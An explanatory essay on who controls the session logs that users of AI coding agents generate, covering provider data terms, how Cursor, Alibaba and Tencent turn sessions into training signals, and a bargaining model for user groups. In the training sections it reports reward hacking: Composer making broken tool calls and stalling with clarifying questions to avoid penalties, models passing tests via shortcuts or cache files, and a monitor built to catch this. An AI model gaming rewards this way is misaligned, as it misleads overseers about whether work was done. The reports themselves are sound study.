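# Collective control of the data generated by users of AI agents

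## What AI agents record about their users, and who controls the records

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a web browser or a set of files. If a user asks why a program crashes, a chatbot offers an explanation, while an agent opens the program's files, runs it, reads the error, changes the code and runs it again. The software logs all of these steps, along with whatever the user types. The companies that run agents train later models on many of these logs, under terms that each user accepts individually, often by opening an account and leaving a default setting unchanged.

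Collective control of this data would mean that users decided together the terms on which it is used. *Interaction data* is everything a system records when a person uses it: inputs, outputs, context, edits and feedback. A *session record* is the step-by-step log of one piece of work with an agent, which engineers also call a trace or a trajectory. The *provider* is the company that runs the system and sets the data terms. Under an *opt-out default*, the provider uses the data unless the user changes a setting, while under an *opt-in rule* it needs the user's permission first.

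Users have *bargaining power* to the extent that the provider would lose something if they refused. How much it would lose depends on each side's *outside option*, meaning what each gets if they reach no agreement. A large provider loses almost nothing when one person refuses, but it might lose more from a coordinated refusal by many people, known as *data withholding* or a data strike. Other instruments are milder. A *transparency code* is a voluntary set of principles on data terms, sometimes with a certifier who checks them. A *data cooperative* is an organisation owned by, and accountable to, the people whose data it manages. *Portability* is the ability to take one's data out in usable form and give it to someone else.

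Farming has the longest record of attempts at collective control of data, which makes it the natural comparison for AI agents. A modern combine harvester logs where it drove and how much grain came off each strip of the field, and it can send the log to the manufacturer or a software company. The log describes the farmer's work on the farmer's own land. The company merges it with logs from other farms into *aggregated data*, in which nobody should be able to identify a single contributor. It also computes *derived data* from it, such as yield predictions and planting advice, which it can then sell. Farmers have contested these arrangements for over a decade. The arrangement with AI agents is much the same. The customer pays for the agent, the agent records the customer's work, and the company gains from the combined records.

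### One coding task, step by step

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair a login page that rejects valid passwords. The request becomes an early entry in a session record, a text file with one line per event. Pearce's *Anatomy of a Claude Code session* reports that every line has a timestamp, and that each message also includes the folder the developer was working in and the software version. According to Anthropic, the file can also hold text that the developer didn't type that day, including the standing instructions that the program sends to the model and the project's own instruction files.

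The agent then searches for the login code and opens half a dozen files, and their names and contents go into the record. When the agent runs the project's tests, the record also stores the command and all its output, including error messages. Information that nobody meant to share can end up in the record at this stage. Anthropic warns that if the agent opens a file of passwords, or a command prints an access key, the log stores the value as plain text.

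A single request to an agent can generate many records. In *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) gathered 635,886 sessions from GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code. The sessions averaged 45.6 tool calls, each a single action such as opening a file or running a command. Work on files made up 39.9% of the calls and terminal commands 37.4%.

Next the agent proposes an edit, which the developer may have to approve, and the approval is data too. In the event logs that Anthropic lets organisations export, each step has a label of "accept" or "reject" and a note of how the decision was made, such as by a standing rule in the configuration, a one-time approval or a refusal. The developer in this example approves the edit, runs the page and sees that the agent has loosened the password check when the real fault is a stray space in the form. They type a correction,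 which is recorded directly after the mistake.

Users often give agents corrections of this kind for free. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had installed a tool that logs their work with coding agents. The developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns (a turn is one prompt and the agent's response) and pushed back in a further 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The share could be quite different in an ordinary company, because these developers were early adopters who had volunteered. It also depends on labels from a language model, which the researchers had checked against human labels.

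Some logs also record whether the developer kept the agent's code. Developers save finished changes in "commits", and the logging tool behind SWE-chat links each session to its commits and marks whether a human or an agent wrote each line. By this measure, Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code agents produced ended up in a commit. Developers chose not to keep most of the rest. A log linked to its commits therefore contains the developer's request, the agent's attempt, the developer's objections, and whether the developer kept the code.

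The finished product shows very little of what an agent's log records. On GitHub, for example, an agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes for others to review. Richards and colleagues point out that the pull request leaves out which files the agent read, which commands it ran, how it responded when tests failed and how much computing it used. Only the log contains these details.

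Who holds the log depends on the product. Claude Code writes its session file to the user's machine and, according to Pearce, does not upload it automatically. The provider still receives much of the same content, because the model runs on the provider's servers and can process only what is sent to it. Anthropic's *Data usage* states that all prompts and model outputs travel over the network. When an agent runs in the cloud, the provider holds everything from the start.

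Outsiders can also hold copies. GitHub displays the logs of its cloud agent on every public project, and Richards and colleagues downloaded them without asking the developers, relying on GitHub's policy that anyone may collect publicly available data. They kept account names but no email addresses or profiles, and released the set under a licence that permits reuse. If a developer later switches off training in GitHub's settings, that copy is not affected.

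### What the providers' terms allow

On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that it would train new models on chats and coding sessions from individual accounts whose users allowed it. It would keep those users' data for five years and continue to keep everyone else's for 30 days. Existing users had until 8 October to decide, and after that date they had to make a selection to continue using Claude.

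Anthropic presents this change as giving users a choice. In *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, Sydney Wheeler (2025) of Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in the terms of online services, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Wheeler explains that Anthropic previously trained on such data only if a user had switched the setting on, and may now do so unless the user switches it off. The two accounts are compatible, because every existing user did have to pass through a screen with the setting on it, which is more than some other providers required. But Wheeler's description better reflects that agreeing to new terms in order to get back to work is a weaker choice than looking for a setting and turning it on.

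According to *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), the setting covers entire conversations, coding sessions, and data from Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome. It excludes incognito chats, as well as raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copies it into the chat. Even if a user has opted out, Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that its safeguards team relies on. Clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button also sends Anthropic the entire related conversation, which it may keep for five years and train on. If a user agrees to share a transcript through Claude Code's satisfaction survey, Anthropic may keep it for up to six months but rules out training on it.

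GitHub's current terms took effect on 24 April 2026 and concern Copilot, its coding assistant. GitHub now trains on the interaction data of individual subscribers unless they opt out. The GitHub list of what this may include is worth reading beside the login example:

- outputs that the user accepted or modified
- inputs, including code shown to the model, and the code around the cursor
- comments and documentation the user writes
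- file names, repository structure and navigation patterns
- use of Copilot's features, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings

Users keep ownership of their inputs and outputs but license GitHub and its corporate affiliates, including Microsoft, to collect and train on them. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, GitHub promises not to pass this material to outside model providers for their own training. GitHub does not train on private code "at rest", meaning code in storage, but when the owner works on that code with Copilot, GitHub treats the snippets Copilot processes like any other interaction data. Users who had already opted out of an earlier data-collection setting stay opted out, and GitHub says that users who opt out lose none of Copilot's features.

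OpenAI trains on content from individuals' use of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. Data sharing is "enabled for you by default" on personal plans, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, and users can turn it off with a setting labeled "Improve the model for everyone". Codex has another setting for training on "full environments", which, judging by its name, covers the workspace as well as the conversation. Changing the ChatGPT setting doesn't change this one, so OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* directs users to a separate page for it. If someone who has opted out gives feedback such as a thumbs-up, OpenAI can still train on the whole conversation.

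Google's setting controls more than the others' do. In the Gemini assistant, one switch, Keep Activity, controls both whether Google saves a person's history and whether it may train models on it. A 2025 version of the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* had the equivalent setting on by default for adults (Google, 2025). Under the 2026 version (Google, 2026), the data includes the model's own "thinking steps", information from connected apps and, for tasks in a remote browser, screen captures and the cookies that keep a user logged in to websites. Google deletes saved activity after 18 months unless the user picks 3 months, 36 months or no limit. With the switch off, Google keeps chats for 72 hours and does not train on them, except for feedback.

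When Keep Activity is off, however, Gemini's connections to services such as Google Workspace stop working. So does Gemini Spark, Google's agent that carries out tasks with a remote browser and a remote computer. A Copilot subscriber can refuse and keep the tool, while a Spark user who refuses has to give up the agent. This is the most consequential difference among the four sets of terms for bargaining, because it determines what an individual loses by refusing.

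In every case, opting out applies only from then on. OpenAI applies an opt-out to new conversations, and GitHub stops collecting data from the moment of the choice. Anthropic also commits to leaving earlier chats out of future training. But according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the data remains in training runs already under way and in models already trained. Training adjusts a huge number of numerical weights slightly for each example, and no identifiable part of the finished model corresponds to one person's session. Even after deleting a log, a provider cannot easily remove its influence from the model except by training again without it.

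Deleting a chat does not always erase it. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or must keep them for security or legal reasons. If a human reviewer has read a chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, disconnected from the account, even if the user deletes the original.

### Consumer plans and business plans

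The terms above apply to *consumer plans*, which are individual accounts under standard terms. *Business plans*, which are accounts under commercial terms, get nearly the opposite treatment. Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024) described this split as the practice of most AI providers, and it has since become something like an industry standard. Barrett's *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026) reports that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default.

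| Provider | Individual accounts whose data may train models | Organisations' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code used from them | Team, Enterprise, government and API: no training unless the customer opts in |
| GitHub | Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Copilot Business and Enterprise, and enterprise-owned repositories: outside the programme |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro; Codex for individuals | ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu, and API: no training unless the organisation opts in |
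| Google | Gemini Apps with Keep Activity on | Work and school accounts: different terms may apply |

The split also determines who counts as "the user". When an employer holds the account, the provider's contract is with the organisation, and the person typing has little formal say. The title of Anthropic's help page for business customers, *How long do you store my organization's data?*, accurately describes the data as the organisation's. An organisation's administrator can enrol it in Anthropic's Development Partner Program, which allows Anthropic to train on the materials it receives. An individual employee cannot enrol the company or, under the published terms, withdraw from a programme it has joined.

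Employers can also monitor the records. Anthropic lets administrators export usage data from every employee's Claude Code to a system the employer chooses. The exported traces omit the text of prompts and the content of tool calls unless someone turns them on, and developers cannot redirect the data once an administrator has set the destination. Employees who want a say over their session records would have to raise the matter with their employer before going to the provider.

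The rules are less clear when people use personal accounts for work. Anthropic's consumer terms apply to the account, so a contractor who runs Claude Code on a Pro plan falls under them whatever arrangements the client has. GitHub's exclusion also depends on who owns the code, since it covers projects that belong to enterprise customers. It does not cover a small client's private project when a freelancer works on it with a Copilot Pro subscription, and the client may never learn that the setting exists.

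Zero retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or outputs, is not part of the standard business terms, but large customers can negotiate for it. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models on every platform that offers them, even for customers who previously had zero retention. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains the company's reasons, which are also relevant to whether providers should keep user data at all.

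### The reasons providers give

One reason to keep records is to detect misuse. Anthropic argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Someone trying to get past a model's safeguards may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, each unremarkable on its own, and an espionage or extortion campaign may leave a pattern that no single conversation contains. A provider that deletes every prompt immediately has no earlier prompts to compare with new ones. In its consumer announcement, Anthropic also says that user data makes its detection systems more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations.

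Safety is a good reason to keep records for a while, but a much weaker reason to train general models on them. Anthropic already separates the two. Business customers of its strongest models accept retention for safety work, but their sessions stay out of training by default. Consumers who refuse training are also still subject to safety review. Any extra safety from the consumer training setting must therefore come from the larger supply of examples, and Anthropic did not quantify that gain in its announcement.

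The other reason is better models for everyone. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) lists exposure to real-world problems as one way its models improve, and Anthropic expects gains in coding, analysis and reasoning. Smaller companies also use this kind of data for training. The code editor Cursor may train on a user's code, prompts and editor actions if the user turns off "Privacy Mode", according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

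GitHub offers the most concrete support for the claim that training on interaction data improves models. Before it used its subscribers' data, it trained on interaction data from Microsoft's employees. It reports "meaningful improvements" as a result, including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, but gives no figures. An acceptance rate is the share of suggestions that developers keep, so GitHub measured the gain with one of the signals it now collects from its subscribers.

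## How user sessions are turned into training for the next model

A developer who rejects an agent's edit makes a judgement that the provider would otherwise have to buy or imitate. To train on it, the provider must first convert it into a *reward signal*, a number or label used in training to mark whether what the model did was good. The value of a session record depends on how much a model improves from such signals, and on how well the provider could train the model without them. Engineers at Cursor, Alibaba and Tencent have published results that give some idea of the improvement.

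### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, and it trains its own model, Composer, to run that agent. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company retrains Composer on its users' reactions several times a day. RL stands for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program makes whatever earned a high reward more likely next time. (The company has since changed hands. SpaceX completed its purchase in August 2026, as Cursor (2026) announced, and at the end of November the editor took the name Grok Build, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.)

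One cycle of the loop runs as follows:

1. Cursor serves the current *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model, to people using Auto, the setting that leaves the choice of model to Cursor.
2. Software in the editor records how those people respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of their sessions. A token is a word or a piece of one.
3. Cursor distils the responses into reward signals.
4. The training program works out how to adjust all of the model's weights in light of the rewards, and applies the changes.
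5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including its own CursorBench, to make sure that nothing has become significantly worse. If the results are good, the new checkpoint goes to users and starts producing data for the next cycle.

All of this takes about five hours. In the login example, the developer typed a correction after finding that the agent had loosened the password check. Jackson and colleagues don't list the exact rewards, but the loop can use signals such as that correction or an edit that soon disappears from the code.

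Coding models train on live user sessions because the alternative is simulation. Engineers can build a good copy of a developer's computer, but they can't so easily copy the developer, who directs the agent and decides whether the result is acceptable. Models that imitate users introduce errors of their own, which training on sessions with real users avoids.

Cursor measured the effect with A/B tests, which compare outcomes between users given different versions of a product. In tests on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency (the delay before a response) fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The two measures of user behaviour may well overlap with what the model was rewarded for. The drop in latency is welcome but only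 loosely connected to what users thought of the code. But a company that can repeat the process every few hours doesn't need a large gain from each round.

Speed also matters because Jackson and colleagues want the data to be *on-policy*, meaning that the model being trained is the same, or nearly the same, as the one that produced the sessions. If last month's Composer often failed to run the tests and this month's runs them, complaints about missed tests correct a fault that no longer exists, and the old sessions contain nothing about the current version's new faults. Training on outdated data also makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the signal is so noisy that the loop needs large batches to make progress.

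A user's reaction to an agent's behaviour is therefore most useful to this loop on the day it happens. A provider that runs such a loop depends much more on a steady supply of new sessions than on its archive, and when a user leaves, the provider loses that user's future reactions.

User reactions are also easy for a model to game. Cursor at first threw out examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Without intervention, its rate of editing would have fallen steeply.

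Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because real users complain, whereas a simulation records a higher score. That seems right but incomplete. In the case of the clarifying questions, Cursor's monitoring caught the problem, while the way the company scored users' reactions at the time was encouraging it. Converting reactions into rewards takes skilled work by the provider, and any claim about what the raw sessions are worth has to account for that work.

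### Learning from complaints: the Qwen experiments

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives the clearest account of how user sessions are turned into training. The Qwen Team, Alibaba's model developers, took sessions in which senior software engineers at the company had used a coding assistant for their daily work, and tried to infer what the engineers thought of the assistant's work from what they typed next.

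Few people rate an assistant's work explicitly. They may type "no, revert it", or rephrase a request, which suggests that the assistant misunderstood it. If they move straight on to a new requirement, they were probably satisfied. To collect these hints, the Qwen Team first removed material such as the assistant's reasoning and long tool outputs from the sessions. A language model, Qwen-Plus, then labelled each round (a user's message and the assistant's full response) in turn as positive, neutral or negative. It gave a level of confidence for each label and had to cite the user's own words as evidence. Its instructions were to lean towards neutral when a signal was ambiguous. It also judged whether the user's verdict was fair, since people sometimes scold an assistant that has done exactly as they asked.

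The resulting dataset contained 125,528 sessions with 535,737 labelled rounds. Excluding the opening rounds that set out the task, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive. Developers rarely commented when things went well. Their complaints were also clearer, with the labelling model assigning high confidence to 81.8% of the negative labels but only 18.7% of the neutral ones. More than half of the complaints concerned errors in execution, and about a fifth concerned misunderstandings. Developers in the public SWE-chat sessions pushed back more than twice as often, so the complaint rate seems to depend a good deal on who the users are and how cautiously the labelling model classifies their messages.

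The Qwen Team then compared three ways of training on the same sessions. The simplest is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce examples. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability $\pi(y_t)$ that the model gives, in context, to each token $y_t$ in the agent's part of a session. It does this by minimising the average of $-\log \pi(y_t)$, which is large when the model gave the recorded tokens low probability. This method ignores the labels, so the model learns to imitate the botched password fix as well as the good one.

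Another method keeps the same formula but multiplies each token's term by 1.2 if the user's reaction was positive, 1.0 if neutral and 0.8 if negative. The model still imitates work that users disliked, but slightly less. Averaged over three public coding benchmarks, this method scored 44.4%, compared with 41.8% for the unweighted version. The score fell to 35.1% when disliked work had a weight of 0.5, and to 37.2% when it had a weight of zero, which discards it altogether. It's odd that a weight of 0.5 did worse than zero, so the exact numbers may not mean much. Still, sessions in which the agent failed seem to contain a lot worth learning, presumably because most steps in a failed attempt are sensible.

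The third method, Span-KTO, can push the model away from bad work. It adapts an existing technique, KTO, that needs only a verdict on each response. Many preference methods need two responses to the same request, with a note of which was better, and ordinary users almost never supply that. A span here is the agent's whole response to one request. The program keeps a frozen copy of the original model and asks how much more likely the model in training is to produce the span than the frozen copy is:

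$$r = \sum_{t}\left[\log \pi(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\right]$$

If nothing has changed, $r$ is zero, and it rises as the model comes to favour that response. The program subtracts $z$, a running average of $r$ over recent spans, to get $a = r - z$. The loss is $-\lambda_w\,\sigma(\beta a)$ for a span the user liked and $-\lambda_l\,\sigma(-\beta a)$ for a span the user disliked. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ sets how sharply it responds, and $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ set the weights of liked and disliked spans. Training lowers the loss, so it makes liked responses more likely and disliked ones less likely. Because $\sigma$ flattens out, training has less effect on a response once its $r$ is far from the average. Neutral spans go through ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

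Span-KTO did best on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, it solved 59.8% of tasks, against 54.2% for plain fine-tuning. The gain was 7.8 percentage points on a multilingual version of the benchmark and 13.3 points on Aone-bench, a private Alibaba benchmark, where the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. On a test of following instructions in large projects, it barely beat the weighted method (67.4% to 67.0%). On tasks the agent couldn't solve, its efficiency score rose by 34.5% and its communication score by 26.5%, as judged by a model.

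Plain fine-tuning used the same sessions, so the 13.3-point difference measures what users' reactions added to the record of the agent's steps, not how much the sessions as a whole improved the model. The largest gain was on Alibaba's own benchmark, after training on sessions from its own engineers, so some of it may come from familiarity with how Alibaba writes software. Similarly, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses in a footnote that an old snapshot of Cursor's codebase was accidentally included in the training data and gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. The improvements on public benchmarks are a safer guide, and they are still substantial.

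### Echo: learning from the code that developers keep

Both Cursor and the Qwen Team use the developer's reaction as a grade. A developer who fixes the agent's code also provides the right answer, and *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, May 2026) shows how to train on these corrections. The paper focuses on code completion in CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding assistant, where the model suggests the next piece of code as the developer types. This is a much simpler job than an agent's, because it involves a single suggestion and no tools.

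The scheme has three states. $C_0$ is the code around the cursor when the model makes its suggestion, $C_1$ is the suggestion, and $C_N$ is the code the developer finally leaves in its place. The aim is to train the model to go straight from $C_0$ to $C_N$. To find $C_N$, the software uses the text just before and just after the cursor as two fixed markers and tracks the text between them. When the developer moves to another file or changes one of the markers, the software records the text between them as $C_N$.

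That text usually contains more than the model should have suggested, since the developer may have gone on to write several more lines. A larger language model trims it to the one unit needed at that moment, without altering the logic. Another check removes broken code, passwords and personal information. Some examples teach the model to suggest nothing, because often the developer was deleting text or just moving around the code. Too many of these examples made the model suggest too little, and at this scale one empty example for every ten others worked best. Dong and colleagues also cut back on very short completions, such as closing brackets, which the model already handled well, and added more medium-length blocks that involve complicated interfaces or business rules.

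CodeBuddy had over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who each made an average of 273 completion requests a day, or about 2.7 million in total. Dong and colleagues trained mainly on a curated set of 50,000 examples, less than 2% of one day's requests.

Over five months, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, while the share of all code that came from the model rose only from 35.2% to 38.3%. The share of code is probably the better measure of usefulness, because a model can raise its acceptance rate by withholding suggestions when it is unsure, and Echo explicitly trains the model to withhold suggestions. The team was also improving its filters throughout the period, so the rise reflects the engineering as well as the data.

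The team then gave the model to users outside the company, where acceptance rose from 25.01% to 37.55%, and the model's share of the code rose from 36.05% to 40.58%. In a separate experiment with Python code, quality kept improving, with some irregular points, as the team increased the data from 30,000 to 200,000 examples. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that more data will keep helping, but an experiment that stops at 200,000 examples can't establish that for the scale at which the largest providers work.

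Echo's examples should also stay useful longer than Cursor's rewards. A grade for the agent's behaviour loses relevance when the agent changes, but code that a developer wrote and kept remains a decent answer to the same problem whichever model is trained on it. Dong and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the code may be a poor answer. Developers often leave a quick workaround in place, and the software can't easily distinguish it from a proper solution.

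### What providers can use instead

*Executable tests* are the cheapest substitute for a user's verdict. A test is a small program that runs the agent's code and checks the result, and the provider can build tests automatically from public projects. The Qwen Team builds them from GitHub pull requests that fixed a reported problem. Its software restores the project to its state before the fix and keeps the accompanying tests if they fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. An agent then attempts the repair and earns a reward if the tests pass. The provider can repeat this as often as it likes without a user present.

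A test replaces the developer running the program to see whether it works, but not the developer's knowledge of what the program is for. If the login task had come with only one test, checking that valid passwords are accepted, the agent's loosened password check would have passed. The Qwen Team found automatically built tasks whose instructions pointed to private Slack discussions, and tests that treated a typographical error as the expected output.

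Models also learn to pass tests without doing the work, for example by finding the original fix online. Without countermeasures, an average of 28.57% of attempts on three benchmarks passed the tests but showed signs of such a shortcut. The Qwen Team then added a monitor that inspects every step of an attempt and penalises suspicious ones. This cut the figure to 0.56%, while the share of solutions counted as honest rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team used the same monitor for training and measurement, so any shortcuts it missed would count as honest. Even so, a provider can evidently fix much of the weakness in tests without asking any users.

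*Synthetic tasks* supply new problems when a model can already solve most of those in its training set and has stopped learning from them. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which it published in May 2026. To make one kind of task, Cursor gives an agent a working codebase with many tests and asks it to delete a feature while keeping the rest functional. The model in training must then rebuild the feature, and the existing tests check its work. Composer trains in a simulated version of Cursor's agent software and is rewarded for brevity and elegance as well as success, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch.

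Such tasks replace the hard problems that users bring, but not the vague, changeable way users present them, because a deleted feature has a fixed specification and existing tests. They also have loopholes. Composer 2.5 once recovered a deleted function signature by finding a leftover cache file and working out its format, and another time it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a library's interface.

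Cursor has since taken this much further. For Grok 4.5, which it trained with SpaceXAI and released in July 2026, engineers specified a problem and how to verify the solution, and large groups of agents built and tested the practice environment. Cursor estimates that some environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. The model was also trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which record how developers work and how agents interact with their tools. Cursor still chose to train on user sessions even though it is one of the companies best equipped to generate tasks, but it hasn't published how much the sessions contributed.

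*Employees' own usage* is the closest substitute, because employees are users doing real work. GitHub reported gains from training on Microsoft employees' sessions and now plans to add those of its own employees. The Qwen experiments also used staff sessions, and Echo's training data came from developers at Tencent Cloud. Of the published results described here, only Cursor's A/B tests show a gain from customers' reactions.

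GitHub says it wants subscribers' data because it covers "a more diverse range of use cases" than staff data. This is plausible, since a student's first project or a small shop's ageing website won't appear often in Microsoft's logs. But Echo is some evidence against it, because a model trained on data from Tencent Cloud's developers improved acceptance slightly more for outsiders than inside the company. Outsiders' acceptance rose in every group of programming languages that Dong and colleagues measured. Code completion may be an easy case, however, because good code in a common language looks much the same everywhere, while the way people give instructions to an agent probably varies more. Only a large employer can rely on staff data, because a start-up with fifty engineers can't collect 125,000 sessions from them in a reasonable time.

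*Simulated users* are the newest substitute. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, October 2026), a paper mostly from Meta's research lab, describes a system that learns to imitate developers from SWE-chat, the public collection of volunteered sessions. The system first drafts general instructions for playing a developer. A language model follows them to write the next message in a real conversation, and the system compares this with what the developer wrote and revises the instructions to reduce the difference. It also profiles each developer on traits such as vagueness, wordiness and readiness to push back, then writes further profiles with the same combinations of traits.

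The simulated developer then takes a coding task that already has tests and reveals it over several turns. It may hold back a requirement, change its mind or report a bug. The system keeps only conversations that seem realistic and in which a weak model struggles but a strong one succeeds. When a model trains on these conversations, the original tests determine its reward.

The gains were large for small models. A model with 4 billion weights improved from 23.0 to 43.2 on multi-turn programming problems, and from 6.0 to 20.6 on SWE-Together, a test of longer software work with a user. A model with 27 billion weights improved from 37.2 to 50.6 and from 34.9 to 38.5 on the same tests. The larger model gained less on SWE-Together, which leaves some doubt about how much the method would help the far larger models that providers sell.

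Simulation replaces the back-and-forth of a session. Li and colleagues note that simulated users can behave unlike real ones or collapse into one generic character, and they use profiles to try to prevent this. A deeper limit is that the simulated developer already has the reference solution, while real developers often discover what they want only when they see a result they don't like. The method also needs some real sessions to start, though few by a provider's standards, and Meta's researchers didn't have to serve those users themselves. Public session records therefore help reduce the need for later ones.

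### Longer tasks and the value of one record

All of these methods work best when feedback arrives soon after the action. At the time of Cursor's post, Composer usually received a user's response within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect longer gaps as agents take on longer tasks in the background and users return only every few hours, or less often. They predict that feedback will become less frequent "but also crisper", because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

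Crisper feedback gives more information about whether a task succeeded but less about why. An agent's attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and Cursor reports that a single reward for the whole attempt may not be enough for a model to learn which decision helped or hurt. Dong and colleagues expect the same problem in projects that last days or weeks, where many proposals contribute to the final code.

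Providers can fill some of this gap themselves. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor found the point in an attempt where the model could have done better, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. It inserted a short hint there, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model to act the same way without the hint. A user who interrupts an agent to say "that tool isn't installed" gives the same kind of correction. Such corrections, which make up much of today's session records, are likely to lose value.

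Judging the finished work is harder to automate. The Qwen Team tried to do so for tasks in which an agent writes a complete project from a description. An evaluating agent inspected up to four attempts at each of 104 projects, and the team checked its judgments against the projects' original tests. With the best of five sets of instructions, the agent picked the attempt with the highest test score 67.4% of the time. That is well above chance and good enough to filter training data better than random selection does, but the agent is still much less reliable than a developer who knows whether the software meets their needs.

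If a developer goes from giving an agent thirty short tasks a day to giving it three long ones, the provider gets about a tenth as many reactions. Because the number of observations needed to detect an effect grows with the square of the noise, each reaction would have to be about a third as noisy for the developer's day to be as informative as before. Nobody has published a measurement of whether it would be. If it isn't, the provider will need more users or more time to gather enough feedback for each update.

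One ordinary record would still be a tiny part of the total. Echo's main training set works out at about five examples per daily user of CodeBuddy, and any one of those users could have dropped out unnoticed. The exceptions would be people who do unusual work. If someone moves an obscure database to a new system over a long session and competently judges the result, the provider may have no similar record, and its staff and simulated users are unlikely to produce one. Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work, and the most useful sessions for those versions would come from the people who do that work.

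## What gives a group of users bargaining power

No daily user of CodeBuddy had any bargaining power alone, but a large enough group would have had some because Tencent would have noticed its absence. How much such a group could get depends on what each side would do if the talks failed.

### How a bargain divides the gain

The usual starting point is a model that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Two parties can both gain from an agreement but must settle how to divide the gain. Write $d_G$ for the group's outside option, $d_P$ for the provider's, and $V$ for the total value the two would have between them if they agreed. Nash argued that they should settle on the amounts $u_G$ and $u_P$ that make the product $(u_G - d_G)(u_P - d_P)$ as large as possible. If one side can pay the other in money, this amounts to splitting the gain equally. Economists often use a looser version,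 in which the group's share of the gain is $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1:

$$u_G = d_G + \beta\,(V - d_G - d_P)$$

The share $\beta$ depends on factors such as which side can better withstand a delay. The term in brackets is the gain being divided. For data, it equals what the provider would lose if the group refused, minus the harm to members from sharing, such as lost privacy or helping a product that may compete with them. If the provider would lose little, the group can gain little, however well it negotiates.

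If talks fail, the provider can still use sessions from everyone outside the group, along with substitutes such as staff sessions and synthetic tasks. The members' alternative depends on whether they can refuse the use of their data and keep the product, as Copilot subscribers can and Gemini Spark users can't. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compared the policies of six U.S. developers and found that some offer no opt-out, so their users can refuse only by leaving. That threat is weak if users have no good alternative. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that once switching is difficult, large platforms can change the terms in their own favour and refuse to negotiate, even in the face of legislation.

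Users can worsen the provider's outside option in two main ways, according to Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Data Leverage*. They can withhold or delete their data, or they can give it to a competitor. (Users could also corrupt their data deliberately, but that would harm everyone who relies on the model and probably breach the provider's terms.)

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the value of interaction data to a provider grows as $p^{0.1}$, where $p$ is the share of users who contribute. Returns then diminish steeply, so the first contributors add far more value than the last. Suppose also that there are 100 million users and that the data is worth $1 billion a year when all of them contribute. If a share $g$ of users withdraws, the provider loses a fraction $1-(1-g)^{0.1}$ of that value.

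| Share of users who withdraw | Value the provider loses | Loss per year | Most the group can claim per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | $1.0 million | $1.00 |
| 30% | 3.5% | $35.0 million | $1.17 |
| 90% | 20.6% | $205.7 million | $2.29 |

The last column assumes that the group captures the whole gain and that its members lose nothing by sharing. If the gain were split equally, each member of the 30% group would get about 58 cents a year.

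The data is worth $10 per user on average, but the provider loses only about $1 if any one user leaves, and it bargains with each user based on that loss. If it paid every user separately for that loss, it would spend $100 million on data worth $1 billion.

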